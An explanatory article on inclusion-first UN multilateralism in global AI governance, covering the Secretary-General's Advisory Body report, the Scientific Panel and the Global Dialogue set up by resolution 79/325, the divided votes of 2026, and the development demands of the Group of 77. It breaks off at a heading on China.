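# Inclusion-first UN multilateralism in global AI governance

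## What the inclusion-first position is and what the UN has set up

Inclusion-first multilateralism is the position that international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) should come from forums open to every country, and that help for poorer countries and a fair share of the technology's benefits should be central to the work. Its supporters object to a practice that became common in the early 2020s, in which a few rich states, often alongside large technology firms, met in small groups to deal mainly with the gravest dangers of the most capable systems. Outsiders use the label "inclusion-first", while supporters usually speak of "inclusive" AI governance and belong to no single movement.

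They share three commitments. The first is that states should settle questions about AI in a universal forum rather than a club. A universal forum is a body in which every member of the United Nations (UN) may take part on formally equal terms. A club is a small group of states, sometimes with firms, that sets rules among its members and may admit others later. The second is that those who can afford it should support capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, institutions, data and computing power to use and govern AI. The third is that access should be fair, so that countries that do not build the leading models can still obtain the technology and share in the gains. Safety is treated as part of this inclusive approach, and the UN presents both the opportunities and the risks of AI as matters that no country can address alone.

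Supporters of the inclusion-first position object to the AI divide, the gap between countries that can build, use and govern AI and those that cannot. This gap extends to rule-making. *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, an article from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA), cites a 2024 UN report that found 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives, while only seven, all developed, took part in every one.

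### Who holds it

UN bodies state the position most often. The United Nations writes of the new yearly meeting on AI that "for the first time, every country has a seat at the table". The UN also recognizes frontier risk, the danger of very large harm from the most capable systems through misuse, accident or loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) records that in September 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequalities.

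Governments of the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, mostly speak through the G77 and China, their main negotiating group at the UN. They emphasize development and sovereignty. In August 2025, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group, asked for "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance" and warned other delegations not to mistake the group's flexibility in negotiations for a retreat on capacity-building.

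Human rights and ethics advocates approach inclusion differently. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, describes the UN meeting as a response to growing imbalances of power, both between governments and between industry, civil society and local communities. The distinction matters because a government may demand a seat for itself without wanting one for its critics at home.

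The remaining holders of the position are civil society groups in the South, which often work with the rights advocates. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a session that the alliance ran in Geneva, straight after the first UN meeting, with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. Participants from the "Global Majority", a name that many of these groups prefer to "Global South", were strongly represented. The position also has supporters in Northern research institutes. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a New York University paper, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argue that the UN must lead.

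### What a UN decision can and cannot do

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. Its resolutions bind the UN's own institutions, so the Assembly can create a body, appoint its members and tell the Secretary-General to staff it. They do not bind states in their own conduct, including on AI. The Security Council, which has fifteen members, five of them with vetoes, can impose obligations on every state, but it has imposed none on AI.

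The Assembly adopts many texts by consensus, which means that no state asks for a vote. A delegation may let a text through and then explain what it dislikes, so consensus does not mean that every state agrees with the text. Any member may instead request a recorded vote, which lists each state's choice. The Assembly did both on the morning of 26 August 2025, according to the UN press account *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It adopted a resolution on AI without a vote. The United States then requested a vote on a technical text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, while 114 states voted in favour and 19 abstained.

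A treaty, by contrast, creates legal duties, but only for the states that join it. The Council of Europe, a regional organisation separate from the UN, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024, the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and opened it to states elsewhere. Everything the UN itself has set up on AI governance rests on recommendations and resolutions.

### From principles to institutions, 2021 to 2025

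In November 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a non-binding text based on human rights. On 26 October 2023, the UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries, who were chosen from over 2,000 nominations and served in their personal capacity. The Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its proposals included a scientific panel and a policy dialogue.

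While it worked, the Assembly passed its first two resolutions devoted to AI, one led by each of the two leading AI powers. The United States led resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024. According to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026), it called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI that respects human rights and narrows the digital divide, and it passed without a vote after more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. China led resolution 78/311 of 1 July 2024, on international cooperation in capacity-building. The Russian business daily Vedomosti reports that 140 countries supported it (*В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией*, 2026). The American text emphasises safety and trust, while the Chinese one emphasises skills and resources, but in 2024 most states supported both.

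World leaders turned these themes into a plan for institutions in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes the Pact as a non-binding agreement with 56 "actions". In the Compact, states decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but they left open how either would work.

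Spain and Costa Rica guided negotiations on that question from January to August 2025. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the draft of 24 June 2025 added an explicit restriction to the non-military domain. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, welcomed it as a substantive step at a time when consensus was hard to find.

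### What the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue may do

The UN General Assembly's Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* of the two bodies (2025), gives the Scientific Panel a narrow task. The Panel's 40 members synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They issue one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add thematic briefs. They may also form working groups, consult outside experts informally and update the Assembly up to twice a year.

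The membership rules are meant to keep the Panel independent and its membership broad. Members serve for three years in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, the Assembly appoints them, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees may not serve. Both candidates and serving members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. One Co-Chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The resolution does not provide for governments to approve the report's wording, which leaves the Panel freer than the UN's climate science panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line.

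The resolution gives the Panel no power to inspect a laboratory, test a model or require a company to hand over data. It is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and its remit excludes military AI. How much it can learn about the most advanced systems will depend on what others publish or choose to share.

The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting, not a standing organisation. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York, on the margins of existing UN conferences. Governments discuss cooperation and exchange experience with companies, academics and civil society. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* reports that non-governmental participants need accreditation and that nobody may attend purely as a private individual.

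The resolution gives the Dialogue two purposes, supporting the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides. It then lists seven subjects, starting with safe, secure and trustworthy systems and then capacity gaps. The other five are the social and ethical implications of AI, the compatibility of different countries' rules, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open-source software, data and models. This arrangement reflects inclusion-first priorities, because a state that cares mostly about frontier risk can raise it but has to do so in a meeting with a development purpose.

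The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. It normally produces a summary that its two Co-Chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, write on their own responsibility. For the second Dialogue, the Co-Chairs must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", which feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.

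Both bodies have limited resources. The Secretary-General must support them within existing budgets, and the resolution only encourages states, firms and foundations to contribute, for example by paying travel costs for participants from developing countries. The UN will publish donors' contributions. Neither body's future is guaranteed, because the Assembly may reconsider their terms at the Compact review, during the session that opens in September 2027.

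### Recorded votes and first meetings, 2026

The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue at an informal meeting on 25 September 2025. Consensus on the Panel broke down when the Assembly had to appoint its members. On 12 February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the 40 names, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports the American objection that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to The Republic, an American newspaper, the US delegate also complained of a "non-transparent" selection and said that Washington would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies open to authoritarian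 influence. Guterres answered that three UN bodies had independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Ukraine objected more narrowly, to a Russian nominee with ties to a state-owned bank.

Supporters of the Panel wanted different things from it. The European Union and the United Kingdom said its legitimacy depended on scientific independence, and the British delegate asked the members to publish their working procedures. China urged the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (2026), asked for a selection process that was both merit-based and regionally diverse.

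The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions (United Nations, 2026). The Panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report there. CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence".

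By then, UN discussion of AI extended well beyond the new bodies. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 speakers raised AI in the Assembly's general debate that month, up from five delegations four years earlier. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

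The sharpest division came two months later in the Second Committee, where all member states consider economic questions before they reach the full Assembly. Russia introduced a draft on support for the Panel and the Dialogue, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The committee approved it in late November by 79 votes to 57, with Brazil, China and India in favour. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions; 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), which relies on the Russian agency TASS, gives 42. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* quotes Russia's deputy ambassador as saying the support came from countries that want a digital future free from the dictates of certain states and corporations.

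Mills calls this the deepest institutional split on AI that the UN has recorded and infers that the 2024 consensus has broken. That is a fair reading of the vote count, but the reasons delegations gave suggest a narrower dispute. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The European Union, which had welcomed the Panel in February, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to steer a separate UN digital process before the real discussion had begun. Only the United States and Paraguay had voted against the Panel's appointment in February, and this time the United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

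The developing countries did not vote as a bloc either. The G77 has more than 130 members, so at least fifty of them withheld their support. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Its reason was an inclusion-first one, even though the text affirmed the UN's role. Mexico voted yes but asked the sponsors to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given.

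The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December 2026. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Assembly's President appointed the Dialogue's Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea, on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments had just divided over a text about supporting the process, and the Co-Chairs must find among them the "common understandings" that resolution 79/325 requires.

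## The Advisory Body's case for universal but light institutions

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Body, makes the most complete argument for universal AI institutions. It is also the source of the count of 118 excluded countries. The body's members included officials, academics, rights advocates, senior executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds research on existential risk. They heard from more than 500 experts in 18 specialist consultations and received over 250 written submissions. The report represents a majority consensus, so no member had to agree with every point. It makes a sweeping claim about who should govern AI but modest proposals for how to do it, and much of the criticism concerns the gap between them.

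### From a borderless technology to a universal forum

The Advisory Body calls the need for global governance of AI "irrefutable". Its first reason is that developers draw minerals and data from many countries and deploy general-purpose systems across borders, while national regulators have no authority outside their own countries. Because a company that builds a leading model can reduce the model's risks before release, it often has more influence over how people in a country use AI than their government has on its own. The Advisory Body also warns that AI development concentrates power and wealth, that nobody understands these systems well enough to control them fully, and that competition may tempt governments and companies to cut corners.

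This reasoning shows that states have to cooperate, but not that all of them have to do so in one place. To support that further claim, the Advisory Body points to what it sees as failings of representation, coordination and implementation in the existing arrangements.

The members argue for universal representation partly on grounds of fairness. They say that people affected by a technology should have a say in its rules, and that a small group of countries tends to leave out issues that matter to others, such as access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in war. They also argue that universal rules would be more effective, because developers can escape rules that cover only part of the world, and a ban on a dangerous kind of system would hold only if every country accepted it.

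A footnote complicates this second argument. Any given AI system becomes cheaper over time and so spreads to more countries, but the most advanced systems become more expensive. The members accept that these are arguably the most important to control. If so, the few states that host them could contain much of the danger for a while without help from other states. The members call this a paradox and do not estimate how long that period might last.

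Coordination is poor both outside the UN and within it. Standards bodies use words such as "fairness" and "safety" without agreed definitions. The UN system has 27 legal and policy instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, but none of its 29 AI-specific documents is binding. Its agencies also deal with different ministries, the telecommunications agency with telecommunications ministries and UNESCO with education and culture ministries, and no agency covers the whole subject. On implementation, the members complain that nobody follows up on the promises governments and companies make, while many countries lack the skills, data and computing power to act on them.

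The Advisory Body admits that the UN is "far from perfect" but prefers it because every state already belongs, existing treaties and human rights law provide shared norms, and predictable procedures can keep hostile governments talking. Yet it describes global governance of every aspect of AI as "impossible and undesirable" because states' interests diverge so widely. The members wanted a universal place to meet and learn, with most rule-making left to national and regional authorities.

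### What the count of 118 measures

UN publications still repeat the Advisory Body's figures on representation. To produce them, the members took seven initiatives from outside the UN and recorded which states had endorsed each one. The sample consists of:

- the 2019 AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states
- the 2019 AI principles of the G20, the group of large economies
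- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI treaty
- a 2022 ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI
- a 2023 statement by the ministers of the G7, seven rich democracies
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

The seven G7 countries had endorsed everything. Another 68 states had endorsed at least one text, and 118 had endorsed none.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven | Share |
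|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 193 | 118 | 61% |

The figure of seven means very little, because only G7 members could sign the G7 statement, so no other country could have endorsed all seven texts. In the full distribution, two states had endorsed six. Both must be outside the G7 and missing only its statement, so nine states would have a full score if that statement were excluded. The figure of 118 would not change, because every G7 member had also endorsed other texts.

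The larger number, 118, depends on a different choice, the Advisory Body's deliberate exclusion of the UNESCO Recommendation and the two Assembly resolutions of 2024. The Assembly adopted the American-led resolution without a vote, and counting that as participation by all 193 members would reduce the 118 to zero. The United Nations report correctly labels its figure as based on non-UN initiatives, but the press release, the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), drops that qualification and describes the 118 as "missing entirely". Excluding the UN texts is reasonable in a test of whether clubs are inclusive, but the resulting figure cannot show that most countries had no part in AI governance anywhere. In the Advisory Body's defence, none of those texts gave states a regular forum to discuss AI.

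The method also favours Europe. The Advisory Body excluded regional work, so an African state gets no credit for the African Union's AI strategy. But it included the Council of Europe's drafting group because countries from other continents had joined it, and this alone gives almost every European state at least one entry. Part of the contrast between Africa's 48 absentees and Eastern Europe's one therefore comes from how the Advisory Body classified these two organisations.

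A missing signature does not always mean that a country was excluded. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley text but not the Seoul one six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse. Some of the initiatives also accept new adherents. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint*, a Brookings Institution commentary, objects that the count overlooks this. He points to the 53 countries that by May 2024 had joined a "friends group" supporting the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. The Advisory Body replies that this openness may not bring in enough countries fast enough. A count of signatures also cannot distinguish countries that helped write a text from those that signed one others had finished.

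After these corrections, the regional pattern is weaker but remains. In mid-2024, most states in Africa, Asia and Latin America had joined none of the clubs' main texts. These regions accounted for 117 of the 118 states that had joined none.

### The seven recommendations and what became of them

The Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 ranked possible international functions by how much authority they would need, from monitoring new developments (the least) to setting norms and securing compliance (the most). The seven final recommendations stay near the end that needs least authority. States have taken up those that provide information or convene discussions more readily than those that need money.

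The Advisory Body asked for a scientific panel of 30 to 50 independent experts who would write an annual report, quarterly digests on AI for development and extra reports when new risks emerged. The Assembly kept most of this but made the thematic work optional. The main change was to appointments. The Advisory Body had in mind a process like its own, in which the Secretary-General chose from a pool of nominees, but states gave the final decision to the Assembly, which made the recorded vote of February 2026 possible.

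States cut back the policy dialogue that the Advisory Body had proposed. The Advisory Body wanted two meetings a year and suggested that one could concentrate on opportunities and the other on risks. The Global Dialogue meets only once a year, so both topics have to share that meeting. The Advisory Body also wanted governments to voluntarily share reports at the meetings of serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. Incident-sharing is not among the seven subjects in resolution 79/325. A government could still raise an incident under the heading of safe and trustworthy systems, but the Dialogue has no standing procedure for it.

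The proposed AI office also exists, though its remit covers digital technology generally. The Advisory Body described a small unit that would report to the Secretary-General and act as the "glue" holding the other proposals together. In the Global Digital Compact, states asked for a new office built on the existing office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opened in January 2025.

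The Advisory Body proposed the standards exchange in response to rapid growth in technical standards. By mid-2024 the main international standards bodies had adopted 117 AI-related standards, many of them for narrow purposes. The Advisory Body wanted a forum that would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify what was missing. The Compact only called on standards bodies to work together. In July 2025 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, and its partners launched a database called the "AI Standards Exchange". A database can serve as the register, the least contentious part of the proposal, but judging the standards requires people with a mandate to do so.

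The Advisory Body proposed a global data framework that would set common principles for the data used to train AI models, with model contracts and trusts through which communities could share data on their own terms. It suggested starting this work in the UN's trade law commission. The Compact instead gave data governance as a whole to a working group under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The group must report to the General Assembly by its 2026–27 session.

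States made their weakest commitments on the capacity development network and the Global Fund for AI, the proposals that most directly required money. The Compact endorsed capacity-building partnerships in general and asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options, which he presented in 2025.

It is hard to say how much of this the Advisory Body caused. According to the OECD's policy database (2025), the seven recommendations inspired the states that adopted the Compact. But the final report came out on 19 September 2024, three days before leaders adopted the Compact and after months of negotiation. Any influence on the text must have come mostly through the interim report, the consultations and the draft that leaked in July.

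### Why the Advisory Body did not propose an agency

The terms of reference had invited detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timetable of a new international AI agency. The members considered the idea at length but declined to recommend one. They said that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that governments had little desire for an expensive new organisation. They had also confined themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. People who commented on the interim report added that states would first need to accept treaty obligations, because without them an agency would have nothing to verify. Some of those consulted, however, asked for an entity with "muscle and teeth".

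Apart from the legal point, these reasons mainly explain why an agency was unlikely in 2024. They don't settle whether the risks would justify one.

The members compared AI with several fields that already had international institutions, but found no suitable model among them. They gave most attention to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which states accept inspections and promise not to build weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The members doubted that this bargain could work for AI. Nuclear programmes depend on specific materials and facilities, largely under state control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, whereas the members expected weaponised AI to be neither. That is plausible for small systems that anyone can copy, but hard to reconcile with their own observation that the most advanced systems keep getting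 more expensive.

Other institutions were partial models. CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools money, talent and equipment, though the members thought AI research needed a more distributed version. The UN's civil aviation agency sets safety standards that governments enforce by controlling access to their markets, but civilian and military aircraft are far easier to tell apart than civilian and military AI. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons show how limits on a technology can become firmer over decades. Restrictions on human cloning show that states can rule out some research altogether.

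Two financial bodies show that compliance does not always require a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, relies on peer review and the damage a bad review does to a country's reputation. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to watch for dangers to the financial system. The Advisory Body praises both for their speed. Both also began with limited membership, which weakens the Advisory Body's claim that AI rules must be global to be effective, unless that claim is about the membership such bodies should eventually have rather than the membership they should start with.

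The refusal was conditional. The members wrote that states might need a stronger institution if risks become more acute and the stakes escalate. They named three possible thresholds: the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain; the use of systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state; and any sign of "superintelligence", or AI far beyond human abilities, which the members said did not exist in 2024. A future agency might then set safety norms, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states kept their commitments and coordinate emergency responses. It might also pool research and share benefits as part of the bargain.

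This condition has practical weaknesses. The members did not specify how to measure the thresholds, and they left member states to decide whether to begin. They wanted the scientific panel to keep watch in the meantime, but without investigative powers the Panel may learn that a system has crossed a threshold only when the developer discloses it. The members acknowledged part of this problem, warning that AI develops so quickly and opaquely that waiting for a threat to appear may leave no time to respond. The divided committee vote of November 2026, on a text that offered the Panel and the Dialogue only support, suggests that agreeing on new powers would be hard.

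### Criticism from opposite directions

Kerry thinks the Advisory Body proposed too much. He was responding to a leaked draft in August 2024, but the passages he disputes largely remain in the final version. He considers the "patchwork" of initiatives a strength and calls it "polycentric governance", a term from the economist Elinor Ostrom. Many overlapping centres can try out solutions, correct one another and keep working if one fails. He thinks a body of 193 states with very different interests would be slower and would deepen geopolitical divisions. He wants the UN to concentrate on spreading access and skills, where broad membership is a clear advantage. He also complains that the draft never specified which AI risk management tasks nobody was already doing.

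Some of this fear has not come true, because the final report describes the UN as a connector between other initiatives, and neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make rules. Kerry's complaint about evidence has proved more accurate. The Advisory Body names some missing functions, such as a common channel for reporting incidents, but it relies heavily on the count of 118, which measures membership, not whether anyone is doing the work.

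Human rights advocates found the proposals too timid. *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), by Global Partners Digital (GPD), a rights organisation that had supported the Advisory Body's work, compares the result to a "plug-in" for a system that needed a more ambitious change. GPD wanted the UN to establish independent risk monitoring before promoting wider access to AI, and to do more to align countries' rules with human rights standards. It also objected to placing most of the new processes under a single office, probably in New York. The UN's existing digital forums are scattered, which makes them inefficient but gives outside groups many places to be heard. The Advisory Body answers that a small office would draw on existing agencies and work with civil society, and that human rights underlie all seven recommendations. The office's openness would depend on access rules, which the Advisory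 Body did not write.

The interim report promised to identify the functions that AI governance requires before choosing institutions. GPD and Kerry want opposite things from the UN, but both think the later text strayed from that order.

Timcke (2024), of the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, argues in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's “Governing AI for Humanity”* that the Advisory Body avoided the question of ownership. He would start with where the data centres are, whose law applies to them and who controls them, and he doubts that appeals to shared commitments can settle these questions. He also finds that the final report gives the concentration of power less prominence than the first draft did, and he sees redistribution as a distant prospect. The Advisory Body does discuss concentration repeatedly, and it proposes shared computing resources partly as a counterweight.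 But it leaves competition policy to national and regional authorities, and says that its proposed fund would not guarantee access to advanced computing. The fund is meant to "put a floor under the AI divide", a much smaller aim than closing it.

Timcke calls the Advisory Body's decision to set weapons aside a significant error. This is partly unfair, because the Body opposed automated decisions to kill and urged states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. But none of its seven recommendations deals with weapons, and it wanted the AI office to focus on civilian uses. At least one member, the lawyer Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, shared Timcke's concern, saying in an interview for Silicon Republic's *UN AI body* that autonomous weapons and other weaponised uses of AI were the biggest threats.

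## The development case made by Global South governments

The Advisory Body argued that because AI crosses borders, every country should share in the institutions that govern it. Governments of the Global South usually start from what their own countries lack. At the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, Uruguay's delegation, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue".

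The group argued that AI could improve schools, health care, farming and public administration, but only where countries have the infrastructure, skills, money and technology to use it. Countries without these will depend on systems that others designed. They will also have little influence over the rules because they lack the expertise to negotiate them. The group expects the next divide to be between countries that can develop, govern and adapt the technology and countries that can only obtain it.

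The group's argument also covers safety. It supports transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias, but says that countries need "concrete support" to put these principles into practice. For example, a law requiring audits of AI in hospitals achieves little if the health ministry has no staff who can carry them out.

The factual premises are mostly sound. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) puts internet use in Africa at 37%, against a world average of 67%. Computing power is far more concentrated. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the Scientific Panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. That leaves about a tenth for all other countries, rich and poor. The G77 welcomed the Panel's findings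 on concentration as confirmation of what developing countries had long said. It did not mention the Panel's finding that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lag behind.

### Four requests and a test of success

The group made four requests in Geneva. It wants capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, with support for universities, research centres and regulators as well as training courses. It wants governments to act on the voluntary financing options that the Secretary-General has set out. It wants the Dialogue to arrange partnerships and technical help as well as exchange views. It also wants the UN's bodies to work together, with the Panel providing evidence, governments giving political direction and the agencies turning both into practical support.

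None of this would oblige a rich country to pay. Technology transfer is still listed as an "integral" part of capacity-building, but the group did not propose a mechanism for it.

The group was firmer about who decides, saying that member states must stay at the centre of the process, with full respect for national sovereignty and "policy space". Policy space, a term from trade and development debates, means a government's freedom to choose its own economic and regulatory course. A country might use that freedom to favour local suppliers, keep certain data within its borders or regulate AI less strictly than Europe does.

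The group also proposed judging the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to "knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships". Observers could in principle count most of these, which makes the test more demanding than usual summit language, but the group set no baseline, target or date. Access is also an ambiguous measure, because a government that signs a contract with a foreign cloud company gains access to technology but may become more dependent.

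### From the launch to Geneva

The Group of 77 changed the wording of its demands considerably over the Dialogue's first year. Iraq spoke for the group at the launch on 25 September 2025 and asked in general terms for "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes". It listed capacity-building, affordable finance, technology transfer and fair access to data. It hoped the Panel's advice would help developing countries achieve "technological autonomy", but did not mention sovereignty.

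By 13 January 2026, when consultations on the format began, the Group of 77 wanted the Dialogue to keep "a strong intergovernmental foundation" so that states' priorities would be central to its results. The group also specified that technology and money should flow in particular from developed to developing countries, a division of duties also found in climate treaties.

The Co-Chairs then circulated a draft programme. On 8 April, the Group of 77 said the draft left out topics including the proposed Global Fund for AI, the effect of AI on jobs and the accountability of technology companies. The group also wanted to discuss the energy and water that data centres use and the minerals that AI hardware requires, many of which come from the South. It added "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN term for sanctions that states impose without the Security Council's authority.

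The sharpest statement came from the Group of 77 on 8 May. The group complained that a few countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", controlled data, infrastructure and computing power, and it insisted that developing countries must not remain "mere consumers". It criticised restrictions on the flow of technology and the use of AI for surveillance and manipulation. It also said that voluntary approaches alone could not deal with systemic risks, which is closer to a demand for binding rules than anything in the other statements. In this statement, the group raised sovereignty and policy space for the first time.

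In Geneva two months later, the group again raised sovereignty and policy space but did not mention the North, technology restrictions, surveillance or the limits of voluntary approaches. It still referred to voluntary financing but no longer named the Global Fund. The setting may explain much of this, since delegations use consultations in New York to bargain over an agenda, whereas the Geneva meeting was a public opening that the group wanted to present as an achievement. The omissions therefore do not prove that its members have given up these demands.

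### Different priorities within the South

In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, also claims that AI is first and foremost a development issue, but its demands are tougher. It wants technology transfer to be "mandated" and the Global Fund established. It favours open-source AI, to keep countries from being locked in to one supplier, and rules that are compatible without being identical. It also wants developing countries to help write safety approaches and evaluation frameworks, and to have institutions that can test AI systems themselves. The G77 described developing countries' role in safety work only in general terms.

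The South Centre's most contentious idea is to classify the data used to train AI as a "sovereign resource", so that developing countries can control how others mine it and receive a share of the proceeds. This would strengthen a government's bargaining position against a foreign company, but it might also obstruct cooperation within the South. A Tanzanian team building a Swahili model, for example, might need Kenya's permission to use Kenyan data. The idea also gives the right to bargain to the state, though the people who produced the data may want something different.

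The African Union, which has 55 members, has concentrated on harms that African countries face themselves. Okolo and Raji describe the continental strategy that its Executive Council endorsed in Ghana in 2024. Its five areas are the benefits of AI for development, African capabilities, governance to reduce risk, cooperation between government and industry, and regional and international collaboration. The strategy sorts risks into four groups:

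- environmental risks, such as electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres' demands on water
- system-level risks, such as bias, discrimination and failures of data protection
- structural risks, including unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, such as misinformation, the erosion of indigenous knowledge and damage to democracy and human rights, a subject that none of the five G77 statements mentions

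The strategy has no separate category for frontier risk. It is non-binding, though it could lead to a binding regional instrument. By July 2025, only 13 African countries had a national AI strategy or draft policy. Okolo and Raji also find that one of Nigeria's AI bills requires risk assessment without distinguishing levels of risk, and they report criticism of a Kenyan bill for weak enforcement. These cases support the G77's emphasis on institutions, because policy space has limited value for a government that lacks the lawyers and engineers to use it.

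Larger emerging economies also have an outlet in BRICS, whose members include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Although BRICS is itself a club, they called for the UN, a universal forum, to be at the core of AI governance. They also called for respect for national sovereignty and help for developing countries.

Brazil, the host in Rio, works with several groups at once. It was a partner country at the G7 summit in France in June 2026 and joined a new Chinese-led organisation a month later. Its Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would regulate AI by level of risk. Brazil therefore does not treat development as a reason to delay strict regulation.

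India made its case through a series of summits that began outside the UN. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first in the series begun at Bletchley to be held in a developing country, and organised it around "people, planet and progress". The summit showed that a development agenda can gain prominence without a UN mandate. India has also kept its distance from China's initiatives. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a declaration on AI by nine leaders of that security and economic grouping. China and India are both members, but India is not among the nine.

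Small and least developed states struggle to take part at all. In April the G77 asked about travel support and interpretation, and urged the Co-Chairs not to schedule sessions at the same time, because many of its delegations are too small to attend two at once. These requests are modest, but they matter a great deal to the inclusion-first position, because a state that cannot afford to send anyone who understands the subject is included only formally.

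### China as sponsor and supplier

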